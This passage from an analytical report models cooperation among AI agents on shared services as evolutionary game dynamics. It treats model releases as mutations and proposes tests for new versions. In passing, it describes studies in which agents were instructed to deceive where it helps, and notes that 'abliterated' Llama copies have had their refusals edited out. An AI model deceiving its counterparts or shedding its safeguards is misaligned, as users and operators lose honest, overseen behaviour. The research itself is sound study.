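Some replacements switch an agent to a different developer's model. Zúñiga Bolívar concluded that the developer predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all the strategies into code, so that differences in coding ability could not be mistaken for differences in attitude.

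With the default prompt and an equal mix, aggressive players won 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 8 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant. The four models averaged 5 per cent, the same as the four Western models in the earlier study, so a developer's country did not predict the result.

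The models differed more when most players started out aggressive. With the default prompt, aggressive players won between 12 per cent (Sonnet 4.6) and 45 per cent (GLM-5.1) of runs across the eight newer models in the two studies. The change between two versions from the same developer can be as large as this 33-point range. Aggressive wins fell by 44 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini, and by 24 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6. Replacing a model with a newer one from the same developer therefore doesn't ensure that an agent keeps its strategy.

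To test how much the translator matters, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate 8 of the 75 strategies in each set. Aggressive wins changed by at most 4 points. The most common winner switched between cooperative and neutral in five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, all of them cases where the two had been close. This suggests that the translator has little effect on aggressive wins, but the test covered only about a tenth of the strategies. In the comparison of old and new Claude and GPT models, the translator changed for nearly all the strategies, so the effect could be larger.

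### Forks and other modified copies

Nobody seems to have measured how a fork behaves on a shared service next to the model it came from. The closest evidence is in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which compared nine open-weight models with people who had played the same game. In it, 625 agents on a grid each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours.

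Two of the nine were "abliterated" copies of Llama 3.1, one small and one large. Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, and it is not meant to affect how the model plays games. But cooperation followed a systematically different path in populations of these copies than in populations of the originals. An operator who adopts a modified copy for an unrelated reason may therefore introduce a mutation unintentionally.

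The size of the effect is unclear. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues plot the paths but don't give numbers for the differences, and they ran most of their tests only once per condition. The larger copy was also compressed, which may explain part of its behaviour.

Llama 4 came closest to the human players' average level of cooperation, but its agents responded differently from the humans to what their neighbours had just done. Two versions of a model could likewise cooperate about equally often while following different rules, and a selfish newcomer might do well in a population of one version and badly in a population of the other.

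### Testing a new version

A developer or the operator of a shared service could test a new version before assuming it inherits the old version's behavior. They should also rerun the old version under the same conditions, because its published results may come from different prompts or a different translator.

1. **Set a threshold.** Decide in advance how large a change in cooperation matters, for example 10 percentage points.
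2. **Run self-play.** Let groups of old agents and groups of new agents play separately, in groups of the size found on the service. Self-play alone is not enough. As Huynh and colleagues point out, an agent that responds to the stakes and one that follows a fixed rule can look exactly alike when they play only against their own copies.
3. **Use scripted partners.** Place one agent with partners of whom none, one, two or more always cooperate. The point at which it stops cooperating shows which trigger strategy it most resembles.
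4. **Mix the versions.** Form groups with every possible split between old and new agents. Huynh and colleagues did this for pairs of different models, with one to five of the six seats for the first model, and rotated the seats so that position could not affect the result. Groups that had been contributing more than enough could absorb the loss when one agent stopped in the last round. Mixed groups also show whether a lone new agent earns more than the old agents around it, and therefore whether selection would spread it.
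5. **Vary the prompt.** Include the prompt that the deployed agents actually use, a neutral rewording, and one that tells the agent to care only about its own payoff. In Huynh and colleagues' game, that last instruction made most models contribute less when there was no risk, whereas neutral wording alone did not. What the prompt says about the other players matters as well. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their agents that their neighbours were human, and report that this substantially affected how they played.
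6. **Add noise.** Reverse some actions at random, at about the rate at which requests on the service fail or arrive twice.

If the agents write their strategies in advance, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiments, running the games takes almost no compute. The test should then include several newly written sets of strategies, since repeating the games with one set cannot show how much strategies vary from one set to the next.

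The number of games needed depends on how much cooperation varies from game to game. To compare two averages, the usual formula for the number of games with each version is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between games and Δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of size Δ. For the larger models in Affonso's study, σ is around 35 points. Detecting a change of 10 points therefore takes

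2 × 7.84 × 35² / 10² ≈ 192 games

with each version. A change of 5 points would take four times as many. Affonso had about 90 games for each Sonnet version, enough to detect a change of about 15 points reliably. In group games, the count is of games and not of players, because all the players in a game react to the same history. A game with six copies of one version is still one observation.

A difference that is not statistically significant does not establish inheritance. A replacement should count as inheritance only if the whole interval for the change lies within 10 points of zero. The interval for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 12, so it does not exclude a change of more than 10 points. With 192 games per version, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the observed difference would have to be 3 points or less to meet this criterion.

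Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. Three prompts, three kinds of scripted partner, and play with and without noise make 18 comparisons, and about one of them would appear significant even if nothing had changed. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent requires a stricter criterion and about 360 games per version in each condition, or 13,000 games in all. Affonso paid about 15 cents per game for Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model in the study, so the full set would cost about $2,000 at that price. A developer who has pinned a version can run these games before switching, but one who relies on an alias may not be able to start until the new model is in use.

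## Checking whether changes are rare enough for the stability analysis

In the booking example, about 22 of the 1,000 assistants change their strategy each week. Whether that counts as rare depends on which theoretical result someone wants to use, because the word covers three separate conditions:

1. Each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears.
2. Selection removes a disfavoured strategy faster than mutation brings it in, so the strategy stays scarce.
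3. The population recovers from one model release before the next.

A population can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a yearly release that changes 50 assistants on the same day fails the one-at-a-time condition, but the service may still recover before the next one.

### One mutant at a time

Fudenberg and Imhof's shortcut, which replaces millions of possible populations with a few uniform ones, requires mutants to arrive one at a time. *How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2011) calculates how low the mutation rate must be for the shortcut to work. In its model, N players each use one of two strategies. At every step, one randomly chosen player mutates to the other strategy with probability μ, and otherwise may imitate another player.

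Wu and colleagues compared the time the population spends in each state with the time the shortcut predicts, and proved two limits on μ. For most games, the shortcut is accurate if μ is well below 1/(N ln N). But in a coexistence game, where each strategy does better when it is rare, μ must be below about N^(−1/2) e^(−N), and even that may not be low enough.

| Players | Limit for most games | Limit where strategies coexist |
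|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 0.002 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 | 10⁻⁴³⁶ |

The gap comes from how long one strategy takes to disappear. Without coexistence, selection or chance eliminates one of the two within roughly N ln N steps. When the two can coexist, selection favors whichever is becoming rare, so the population becomes uniform only if chance outweighs selection over many steps. The wait for this grows exponentially with N, and changes are rare enough only if the next mutation comes after it.

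Both limits are order-of-magnitude estimates that depend on the payoffs. Suppose that 100 players earn 2 against the other strategy and 1 against their own, and that a player copies someone who earns one unit more 73 per cent of the time. For an error of 5 per cent, the formula puts the limit near 10⁻¹⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴⁵. If ten of the players reconsider each week, that still allows only one mutation in about 150 billion years. For the looser limit, when neither strategy has any advantage, an error of 5 per cent among 100 players requires a μ of about 0.00005, which is 45 times lower than the table's 0.002. The gap between the two kinds of game closes only when selection is so weak that chance decides most outcomes.

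Under the looser limit, the whole population may produce at most one mutant every ln N turnovers, where one turnover is N steps. That is one mutant every 5 or so turnovers for 100 players and every 14 or so for a million. A service with more users therefore needs a much lower mutation rate per assistant.

Suppose a tenth of the booking service's users reconsider each week. The 1,000 assistants then have about 100 reconsiderations and 22 mutations a week, which makes μ about 0.18. The limit is 0.00014, or roughly one changed assistant every 69 weeks. The service's μ is more than a thousand times that limit, even on the favourable assumption that no strategies coexist.

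Coexistence is normal in group games, because Molander's stable state is a mixture. Wu and colleagues proved their limits for two-player games with two strategies, and only conjecture that the looser limit extends to more strategies when no stable mixture exists. But the same mechanism operates in groups, since selection keeps both residents present. Anyone who uses the uniform-population shortcut for such a game is analysing states that the population is hardly ever in.

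Molander's own analysis requires a weaker condition. It allows the resident population to contain a mixture of strategies, but each mutant must still disappear or become established before the next one arrives. In groups of three with P = 0.4, an s₂ player's share takes 83 generations to halve. If a generation lasts a week, about 1,800 changes of strategy would occur among the 1,000 assistants in that time, so this condition fails too.

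Some services involve more than one population, as when booking assistants deal with hotels' pricing agents. Veller and Hayward (2018) extended the shortcut to such cases in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*. Each mutant must then take over its population or die out before another appears in any of the populations, so updates to the hotels' agents must be counted along with updates to the assistants. This requirement is easier to meet in one way if assistants play only against hotel agents. An assistant's earnings then don't depend on how many other assistants share its strategy, so two kinds of assistant have no tendency to keep each other from dying out while the hotel agents stay the same.

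### Mutation weaker than selection

Failing the one-at-a-time condition does not make the stability analysis useless. Many mutants can be present at once and still be too few to matter. To estimate how many there will be, Eriksson and Lindgren add a mutation term to the replicator equation:

x′ₗ = xₗ + δ (fₗ / f̄ − 1) xₗ + δμ [1/(n + 1) − (fₗ / f̄) xₗ]

Each newly selected player mutates with probability μ and then draws one of the n + 1 trigger strategies at random. While a disfavoured strategy is scarce, it gains δμ/(n + 1) of the population per generation and loses a fraction r of its own share to selection. The two flows balance when

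share ≈ δμ / [(n + 1) r].

For groups of three with μ = 0.001, the inflow is 0.1 × 0.001 / 4, or 0.000025 per generation. At P = 0.4, selection removes s₂ at a rate of 0.0083, so s₂ settles at 0.3 per cent of the population. At P = 0.49 the removal rate is only 0.00033, and the same trickle of mutants gives s₂ a share of 7.5 per cent. The half-lives calculated earlier for T = 1.2 give the other values:

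| P | s₀ (always cooperates) | s₂ (stops unless both others cooperate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.30 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.49 | 0.03% | 7.5% |

At P = 0.49 the stable state contains only 9 per cent s₁ players, so Molander's analysis no longer describes a population with 7.5 per cent s₂. That estimate is also doubtful, because it assumes that s₂ is too rare to affect anyone's payoff. A mutation rate of 0.001 is also very low. Only a tenth of players are reselected each generation, so one player in 10,000 mutates.

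The condition also gives the highest tolerable mutation rate. If no disfavoured strategy should hold more than 1 per cent of the population, then in groups of three with P = 0.4, at most 0.033 per cent of players may mutate per generation. For 1,000 assistants and weekly generations, that is one changed assistant every three weeks. The booking service has 22 a week, about 66 times the limit. If every user chose again each month, a generation would last three days and the service would exceed the limit by a factor of about 29. It could pass this test only if nearly all the changes were harmless.

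Random mutation is a generous assumption here because assistants that move to the same new model probably change in the same way. If every mutation produced the same strategy, that strategy's share would be four times the one in the table.

The stability analysis requires a lower mutation rate in larger groups. Eriksson and Lindgren ran their equation with a mutation rate, μ, of one in ten million. The outcome was indistinguishable from the stability analysis in groups of three but differed significantly in larger groups. A mutation rate that is low enough for groups of three may therefore be too high for groups of ten.

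The equation also treats the population as infinite, but 0.3 per cent of 1,000 assistants is only three, and chance can easily double or eliminate them. In *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, Eriksson and Lindgren separated two sources of chance. The random timing of mutations made little difference in a population of 10,000, but randomness in who gets copied mattered much more. For one set of payoffs in groups of six, a population of 100 million followed the equation, while populations of a million departed from it significantly. This is a hard case, because the equation itself never settles for those payoffs. Even so, the operator of a service with a few thousand agents should simulate individual agents as well as solving the equation.

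### Recovery between releases

Some agents, such as the 360 assistants on a shared alias, change together rather than at a low, steady rate. Whether their changes are rare enough depends on how the time between releases compares with the time the population takes to recover.

Suppose that each release pushes the population the same distance d away from its stable state, in the same direction. Between releases, selection shrinks the displacement at rate r. After τ generations, a displacement D has fallen to D e^(−rτ), and then the next release adds d. The cycle repeats itself once

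D = D e^(−rτ) + d, so D = d / (1 − e^(−rτ)).

D is the displacement just after a release. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast for any real service. They use groups of three with T = 1.2 and P = 0.4, where half the population plays s₁ in the stable state and r is 0.0083. Each release turns 5 per cent of the population from s₁ players into defectors. On the booking service, that would be 50 assistants, or about one in seven of the 360 on the shared alias.

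| Interval between releases | Displacement after 1 release | After 3 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 generations | 5 points | 8 points | 8 points | 8 points |
| 12 generations | 5 points | 14 points | 33 points | 53 points |

The population stays close to its stable state when releases are 120 generations apart. With only 12 generations between releases, the formula eventually gives an impossible loss of 53 percentage points from a group that makes up 50 per cent of the population. The estimate fails because r describes recovery near the stable state, and recovery is weaker further away. Under the full selection equation, the last s₁ players disappear after about a dozen of these releases.

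The full equation also gives a limit on how fast selection can undo changes. In this example, s₁ never regains more than about 0.11 percentage points per generation, whatever the current mix of the population. Releases that each remove 5 points must therefore be at least 47 generations apart, or s₁ will lose points faster than selection can restore them.

How long that is depends on how quickly users switch. The next table uses two of the speeds from the conversion to calendar time.

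| Interval between releases | All users choose monthly | 10% choose monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 12 generations | 5 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 47 generations (least that recovery allows) | 20 weeks | 204 weeks |
| 83 generations (one half-life) | 36 weeks | 361 weeks |
| 120 generations | 52 weeks | 522 weeks |

A yearly release is therefore harmless if all users choose every month, but ruinous if only a tenth of them do. OpenAI's chat-latest alias also typically pointed to the same model for five weeks, so assistants that follow such an alias would fail this check even with the faster users. Claude Sonnet releases were 16.6 weeks apart on average, which is below the 20-week minimum.

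The half-life gives a rough rule for other cases. If releases come one half-life apart, the long-run displacement is twice what a single release causes. It is only 14 per cent more than a single release causes if they come three half-lives apart, and about 15 times as much if they come a tenth of a half-life apart. An operator can multiply the expected effect of one release by the factor for their release interval and check whether the result is still small. If it isn't, the formula is no longer reliable, and only a simulation will show where the population goes.

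The displacement depends heavily on the assumption that every release pushes in the same direction. If each release were equally likely to add or remove 5 points, the pushes would partly cancel, and with releases 12 generations apart the typical displacement would be about 12 points instead of 53. Affonso's results support some cancelling, since five of the nine version changes raised cooperation and four lowered it. But cooperation fell sharply twice in a row in the GPT Mini line, so an operator whose users mostly follow one line of models should not count on releases to correct each other.

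A fixed loss of 5 points is also a simplification. A release would probably convert fewer s₁ players as they become rarer, which would slow the decline. But the illustration covers only the balance between s₁ and defectors. In groups of three with P = 0.2, unconditional cooperators have a half-life of 423 generations, so releases that created them would need to be much further apart.

### How long the long-run prediction takes to arrive

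Even when mutation is rare enough, a correct long-run prediction can describe a future too distant to matter. Economists encountered this problem in coordination games, where two conventions can each sustain themselves. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which mutations can occur in every period, and found that these mutations sharply reduce the set of equilibria that last in the long run. Whether an equilibrium lasts depends on how many players must mutate at about the same time to overturn it.

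Tit-for-tat and always-defect form such a pair. In a population of 100 with the payoffs used earlier, four simultaneous tit-for-tat mutants are enough to overturn universal defection, while overturning universal tit-for-tat takes 97 defectors. The long-run prediction therefore strongly favours tit-for-tat. But if each player has a 0.1 per cent chance of mutating into a tit-for-tat player per period, and selection removes any smaller group of mutants before the next period, four or more appear together only about once in 275,000 periods. If a period is a week, a population that starts with defection would take about 5,300 years on average to switch to tit-for-tat.

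Raising the chance of mutation to 1 per cent cuts the wait to about a year. Rarer mutation therefore makes the prediction sharper but lengthens the wait. Population size has an even stronger effect. Among 1,000 players, changing the convention takes 29 simultaneous mutants, and at a 0.1 per cent chance of mutation the wait exceeds 10³¹ periods. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that such waits are very long when everybody interacts with everybody but much shorter when players interact only with neighbours, because a few mutants can then take over one neighbourhood at a time. Assistants that deal mainly with a small circle of others might also change convention sooner than this calculation suggests.

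Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, measure the wait directly. Their mixing time is how long it takes until the chance of finding the population in each state is close to its long-run value, whatever state the population started in. They compared it with the fixation time, which is how long one strategy takes to eliminate the other when there is no mutation. Stronger selection moves the two in opposite directions:

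| Game | Fixation time under stronger selection | Mixing time under stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Longer | Shorter |
| Coordination | Shorter | Longer |

In a coexistence game, selection quickly brings the population to a stable mixture but prevents either strategy from taking over. This is why a group game whose stable state is a mixture can fail the one-at-a-time condition by a wide margin and still settle fast. The mixing time is the better guide to when the population will reach that state. In a coordination game, selection quickly makes the population uniform and then holds it there, so the time needed to switch to the other convention grows exponentially with population size. The starting point may therefore matter more than the long-run prediction for as long as the service exists.

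Most of these models also hold the mutation rate constant, whereas releases come in bursts. Tieman and Houba (1998), in *A Note on Varying Mutation Rates in 2 × 2 Coordination Games*, let the rate vary at random in the model of Kandori and colleagues. They found that assuming a constant rate with the same average systematically underestimates the time spent in the less robust equilibrium. So an operator who treats 360 simultaneous changes as if they were spread evenly over five weeks will be too confident that the more robust equilibrium prevails.

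Another option is to analyze stability at a fixed rate of mistakes instead of assuming that the rate approaches zero. *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games* defines an outcome as epsilon-stable if it is the most likely one in the long run at a given rate of mistakes, and gives conditions under which the usual analysis, which takes the rate to zero, is a good approximation. A fixed rate is more natural for AI agents because developers' release schedules set the rate, and nothing makes it tend to zero.

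### What recent studies of language models assume

Experiments with language models often borrow one of these assumptions when they move from measured games to long-run predictions.

| Study | Population in the evolutionary model | Mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 100 | Vanishingly rare |
| Huynh and colleagues | Up to 30 | Vanishingly rare |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Infinite | None |
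| Zúñiga Bolívar | 12 | None |
| Willis and colleagues, current version | 512 | 0.25% per gene |

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma at different payoff scales. For comparison, they calculated how four simple strategies would evolve in a population of 100. Always-defect prevailed 61 per cent of the time at the original scale and essentially always at a hundred times that scale. They repeated the calculation for 80 combinations of population size, selection strength and error rate, but kept mutation vanishingly rare in all of them.

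For a population of 100, the looser limit would allow at most about one mutation in 460 updates. Mutations may need to be far rarer for one pair of rules, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. Players in the calculation make a mistake 5 per cent of the time, and under those conditions each of these rules earns more than the other when it is rare, so the two can coexist. The stricter limit then applies to them once the payoffs are large enough for selection to be strong. Han and colleagues reasonably present the calculation as a reference point, not a forecast.

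Their experiment also shows one way many agents could mutate at once. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game strategically unchanged, yet Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 per cent of rounds when payoffs were a hundredth of their original size and 91 per cent when they were doubled. If a booking service began reporting costs in different units, its assistants might change their strategies even though nobody had replaced a model.

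In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents write programs that can read each other's code before they play. The agents all run on Kimi-K2 but come in three types, instructed to maximise payoffs, to do so without deception, or to deceive where it helps. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured what each type earns against each other type and put the averages into the replicator equation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of the honest type was stable, and so was a population of the deceptive type. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

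Their equation has no mutation term and holds earnings fixed. A new version of Kimi might write different programs under the same three instructions, which would change every type's earnings at once. The result therefore applies to a period between releases, and only if that period is long enough for selection to act.

Willis and colleagues include mutation explicitly, so their simulation does not have to meet the one-at-a-time condition. The simulation would not meet it, because about 0.5 per cent of its updates are mutations and the limit for 512 users is about 0.03 per cent. Other studies could also include mutation explicitly. A population of 100 players with four rules has 176,851 possible compositions, which is too many to study by hand but easy to simulate at a mutation rate estimated from the release records.

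## Predicting cooperation when mutations are frequent

With 22 changed assistants a week, the booking service is far outside the range where the stability analysis applies, so that analysis can't predict how much its assistants will cooperate. They won't necessarily cooperate less, since in several models frequent mutation produces more cooperation than rare mutation does. Predicting whether it will raise or lower cooperation here requires a calculation that includes the mutations.

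### Group games with a steady flow of mutants

Eriksson and Lindgren ran the selection equation with its mutation term for groups of four, setting μ to 10⁻⁴, so that one newly selected player in 10,000 mutates. They covered the whole range of P and T. One set of runs started with only defectors, and another with only s₃ players, who cooperate as long as all three others do.

| P | Stability analysis | Start with defectors | Start with s₃ |
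|---|---|---|---|
| Most values below 1/3 | s₁ and defectors | s₁ and defectors | Cooperative in some places |
| Around 1/3 | s₁ or s₂ and many defectors | Cooperative, or cycling | Cooperative in most places |
| Most values from there to 2/3 | s₂ and defectors | s₂ and defectors | Mostly cooperative, mainly s₃ |
| Above 2/3 | No evolutionarily stable state | Cooperative, mainly s₃ | Cooperative, mainly s₃ |

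Near P = 1/3, the stability analysis predicts very little cooperation because conditional cooperators are scarce there. With mutation, the population settles into a mixture of every strategy except unconditional defection, or it swings between cooperation and defection. Selection is so weak near this value that even a very low mutation rate changes the outcome. When P is above 2/3, mutation stabilizes the cooperative populations that Molander found, which otherwise resist defectors but not drift.

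The starting population matters most between 1/3 and 2/3. Two services with the same payoffs and mutation rate could therefore differ permanently because one began with demanding cooperators.

Eriksson and Lindgren raised the mutation rate μ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in groups of six with T = 1.6. Within each of Molander's intervals, the predicted mixture of conditional cooperators and defectors survived at low and middle values of P. At the upper end, a cycle or a mixture of more than two strategies replaced it, and average payoffs were higher. These cooperative ranges of P widened as the mutation rate rose, and larger groups have more of them because they have more intervals. At T = 1.2 and a mutation rate of only 10⁻⁷, average cooperation stayed high as groups grew to ten, although the stability analysis predicts it will nearly vanish.

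In groups of three, a low rate of mutation can sustain cooperation. Suppose T = 1.2, P = 0.2 and all players start as s₂. When mutations are rare, the share of s₁ can drift upward until defectors earn more than cooperators. Random mutation counteracts this drift by pushing the shares of s₀, s₁ and s₂ back towards equality. Solving the equation for small μ gives a stable population of about 31 per cent s₀, 37 per cent s₁ and 32 per cent s₂. This population has enough s₂ players to reduce a defector's payoff in most groups, so a defector earns about 0.76 while the others earn 1. Mutation keeps producing defectors, but they stay about as rare as the mutations themselves.

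### How a cycle unfolds

Eriksson and Lindgren plot one cycle in detail, for groups of six with T = 1.6, P = 0.33 and μ = 10⁻⁴. It goes through these stages:

1. Almost everyone cooperates. Defectors are so rare that all the other strategies earn practically the same, and selection among them nearly stops.
2. Mutation slowly evens out the shares of these strategies. Demanding players, who stop as soon as one other player defects, lose ground to tolerant ones.
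3. Eventually so many groups tolerate a defector that defectors earn more than cooperators. They spread quickly and cooperation breaks down.
4. The population approaches the mixture of s₂ and defectors that the stability analysis predicts for this value of P, and it stays near it for a while.
5. The most demanding conditional cooperators, s₅, start to replace defectors. An s₅ player cooperates only if all five others do, so it runs little risk, and mutation keeps supplying more of them.
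6. Once s₅ is common enough, s₅ and s₂ grow together and defectors fall to a very low level. Cooperation returns, and the cycle starts again.

The population spends most of this cycle cooperating. The second stage is the slow one because only mutation changes the shares, at a rate of δμ per generation. The period is roughly proportional to 1/(δμ), which is 100,000 generations here. That is about 1,900 years with weekly generations and about 800 with three-day generations. Anyone who watched such a service for a decade would see a cooperative phase or a breakdown, and the long-run average would be little help in predicting which.

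Finite populations can also cycle where an infinite one would settle down. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, studied always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with a small payoff deduction for playing tit-for-tat. The random timing of births and deaths kept setting off noticeable swings between cooperation and defection, even among 10,000 players. In one case, with 12,000 players and a 1 per cent chance of mutating to each of the other two strategies, the typical swing works out at about 60 turnovers of the population. If a tenth of users chose again each week, that would be some 12 years. Bladon and colleagues warn that an observer who watches for much less than one cycle may see unconditional cooperators stay ahead of both other strategies throughout.

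These two-player swings run from defectors to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperators, and back to defectors. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) asked how much the swings depend on the kind of mutation. Without mutation, defectors take over in their model, because tit-for-tat carries a slightly larger payoff penalty than unconditional cooperation. They then allowed mutation from only one strategy to one other, such as from always-defect to always-cooperate. Each of the six possible mutations produces lasting cycles with substantial cooperation at some combinations of mutation rate and penalty. When the mutation is from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate, universal defection remains stable alongside the cycle, so the outcome again depends on the starting population. If that mutation is too frequent or the penalty too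 large, defectors win from almost every start.

### Why variety helps in two-player games

Tkadlec and colleagues give the most detailed account of why mutation can favour cooperation. They use the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. One example has b = 1, c = 0.7 and three strategies: always-defect, always-cooperate and generous tit-for-tat, which responds to cooperation by cooperating and to defection by cooperating 10 per cent of the time.

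In a population of 100, cooperation was around 90 per cent when between 2.5 and 6 per cent of strategy updates were mutations. When 0.4 per cent or fewer were mutations, almost everyone defected almost all the time. Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons for this difference, both of which can be seen in the payoffs.

First, variety undermines defection. With these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat earns more than always-defect only once it makes up about 26 per cent of the population. If mutation is very rare, the strategy has to spread from a single player to that share by luck. Frequent mutation keeps adding players who use it, so the lucky spread can start from more than one player.

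Variety also protects reciprocators from a build-up of unconditional cooperators. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of generous tit-for-tat players, as they can with ordinary tit-for-tat, and in the generous case a share of about 22 per cent is enough to let defectors invade. But if mutation keeps 2 per cent of the population defecting, an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 in each round with a defector, while a generous reciprocator loses only 0.07. The unconditional cooperator then earns about 0.013 less on average, so selection can act against it.

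Two further tests support this account. When only generous tit-for-tat and always-defect were available, raising the mutation rate produced no comparable peak in cooperation. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always-cooperate with a second copy of always-defect, cooperation was high whenever the mutation rate was low enough, even though two thirds of all mutants were defectors. Rare mutation thus harms cooperation in the full model largely because unconditional cooperators let defectors invade.

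More frequent mutation helps cooperation only up to a certain rate. If every update is a random draw from all the strategies that react to the partner's last move, players cooperate half the time. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because selection is strong enough to favour defectors over a random mix of strategies but too weak for reciprocators to spread. Cooperation jumps at a mutation rate of around 10 per cent, peaks at a rate near 1 per cent, and has mostly disappeared by 0.01 per cent. The exact values depend on the payoffs and population size.

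Nowak extended this work to larger populations and much less favourable payoffs. With c = 0.95, two cooperating players share almost no surplus, so cooperation is hard to establish. In a population of 1,000 under strong selection, he found three regimes:

- With mutation rates below 0.0001, the population spent some of its time cooperating but more of it defecting.
- Between 0.005 and 0.05, it cooperated nearly all the time.
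- Above 0.05, it spent nearly all its time at intermediate levels of cooperation, because mutants arrived faster than selection could sort them.

Stronger selection did not always help cooperation. When Nowak made players respond a hundred times more sharply to payoff differences, majority cooperation occurred over a narrower range of mutation rates, beginning only at about 0.006. Defection had become harder to escape, so the population needed more mutants to do so.

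The effect of mutation on how long cooperation lasts depends on population size. Under somewhat weaker selection, periods of cooperation in a population of 1,000 lasted up to about 50,000 generations when the mutation rate was near 0.0003, about 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. In a population of 100, more mutation only shortened these periods. Cooperation still became more common overall at intermediate mutation rates, because mutation also shortened periods of defection, from 270,000 generations to a few hundred. But cooperation peaked at a much lower level than in the larger population.

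In Nowak's model, everyone may revise their strategy once per generation. If a tenth of users reconsider each week, a generation lasts ten weeks, and a few hundred generations take several decades. Cooperation might therefore take that long to emerge in a service that began with widespread defection, even at a helpful mutation rate.

The booking service would not be in the helpful range anyway, because its mutation rate is roughly 0.2. To lower the rate to 0.05 with the same number of changes, about 440 users would have to choose again each week instead of about 100. If only about 100 did, at most about five assistants could change. The 0.05 limit comes from a two-player game with one set of payoffs, so it is only a rough guide for a service with many users.

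### When frequent mutation does harm

Whether variety helps depends on what sustains cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), players occupy a network and cooperators survive by forming clusters. Cooperation can withstand some mutation, but when mutation is frequent and other conditions are unfavourable, defectors keep appearing inside the clusters and cooperation collapses. Assistants that deal mainly with others from the same developer could be similarly vulnerable, since one changed assistant would have cooperative neighbours to exploit.

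Mutation can also break the link between how a player looks and how it behaves. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) studies players who recognise similar partners by visible traits. If players have only one trait and it changes very often, the paper's formula requires the benefit of cooperation to be at least about 2.2 times its cost, even when strategies rarely mutate. The required ratio grows without limit as strategies mutate more often. With two or more such traits, the rate of strategy mutation makes no difference, and any benefit greater than the cost is enough.

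Some models have no feedback of either kind. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) describes players who revise their own actions without copying others, in games where each player's gain from switching doesn't depend on what the rest do. If mutation towards cooperation and towards defection is equally likely, it pulls average cooperation towards one half, raising it in a mostly selfish population and lowering it in a mostly cooperative one. A higher level of cooperation after many mutations may therefore mean only that the mutants were more cooperative than the players they replaced.

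Whether mutation raises or lowers cooperation can also vary within one model. In the group game of *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026), players must contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and some adapt to circumstances. More mutation significantly raised cooperation when the adaptive players were reluctant to defect. An operator would need to know how readily the service's agents switch to defection before counting on the same effect.

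### Mutants that appear in response to defectors

So far, mutants have appeared regardless of what the population was doing. *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation* (Pal, Lambert and Nowak, 2025) studies mutation that occurs only when defectors are present. The population starts with 100 unconditional cooperators, one of whom then becomes a defector. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the paper's formula gives the defector's strategy a 65 per cent chance of taking over if nobody mutates after that.

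In the rescue version, newly copied cooperators have some chance of switching to another strategy while defectors are present. Tit-for-tat worked best among the 16 fixed rules that depend only on the previous round. It suppresses defectors. Unconditional cooperators can then replace it, because players in this model sometimes make mistakes and tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other for them.

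Intermediate rates of switching restored unconditional cooperation most often. Higher rates removed defectors more effectively but could leave mostly tit-for-tat players. Allowing those players to switch back once the defectors were gone solved this problem. If the response began only after 25 players were defecting, tit-for-tat could still bring the chance of recovery close to one, while most other rules barely raised it. Some rules, such as cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators, were worse than no response.

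This mechanism requires a way to detect defectors and a well-chosen response, and random variety provides neither. An ordinary model release doesn't rescue cooperation in this way, because developers don't time releases to the arrival of defectors on a particular service. Switching assistants to a stricter prompt whenever flooding appeared would more closely resemble this mechanism.

### Whether the results carry over to AI agents

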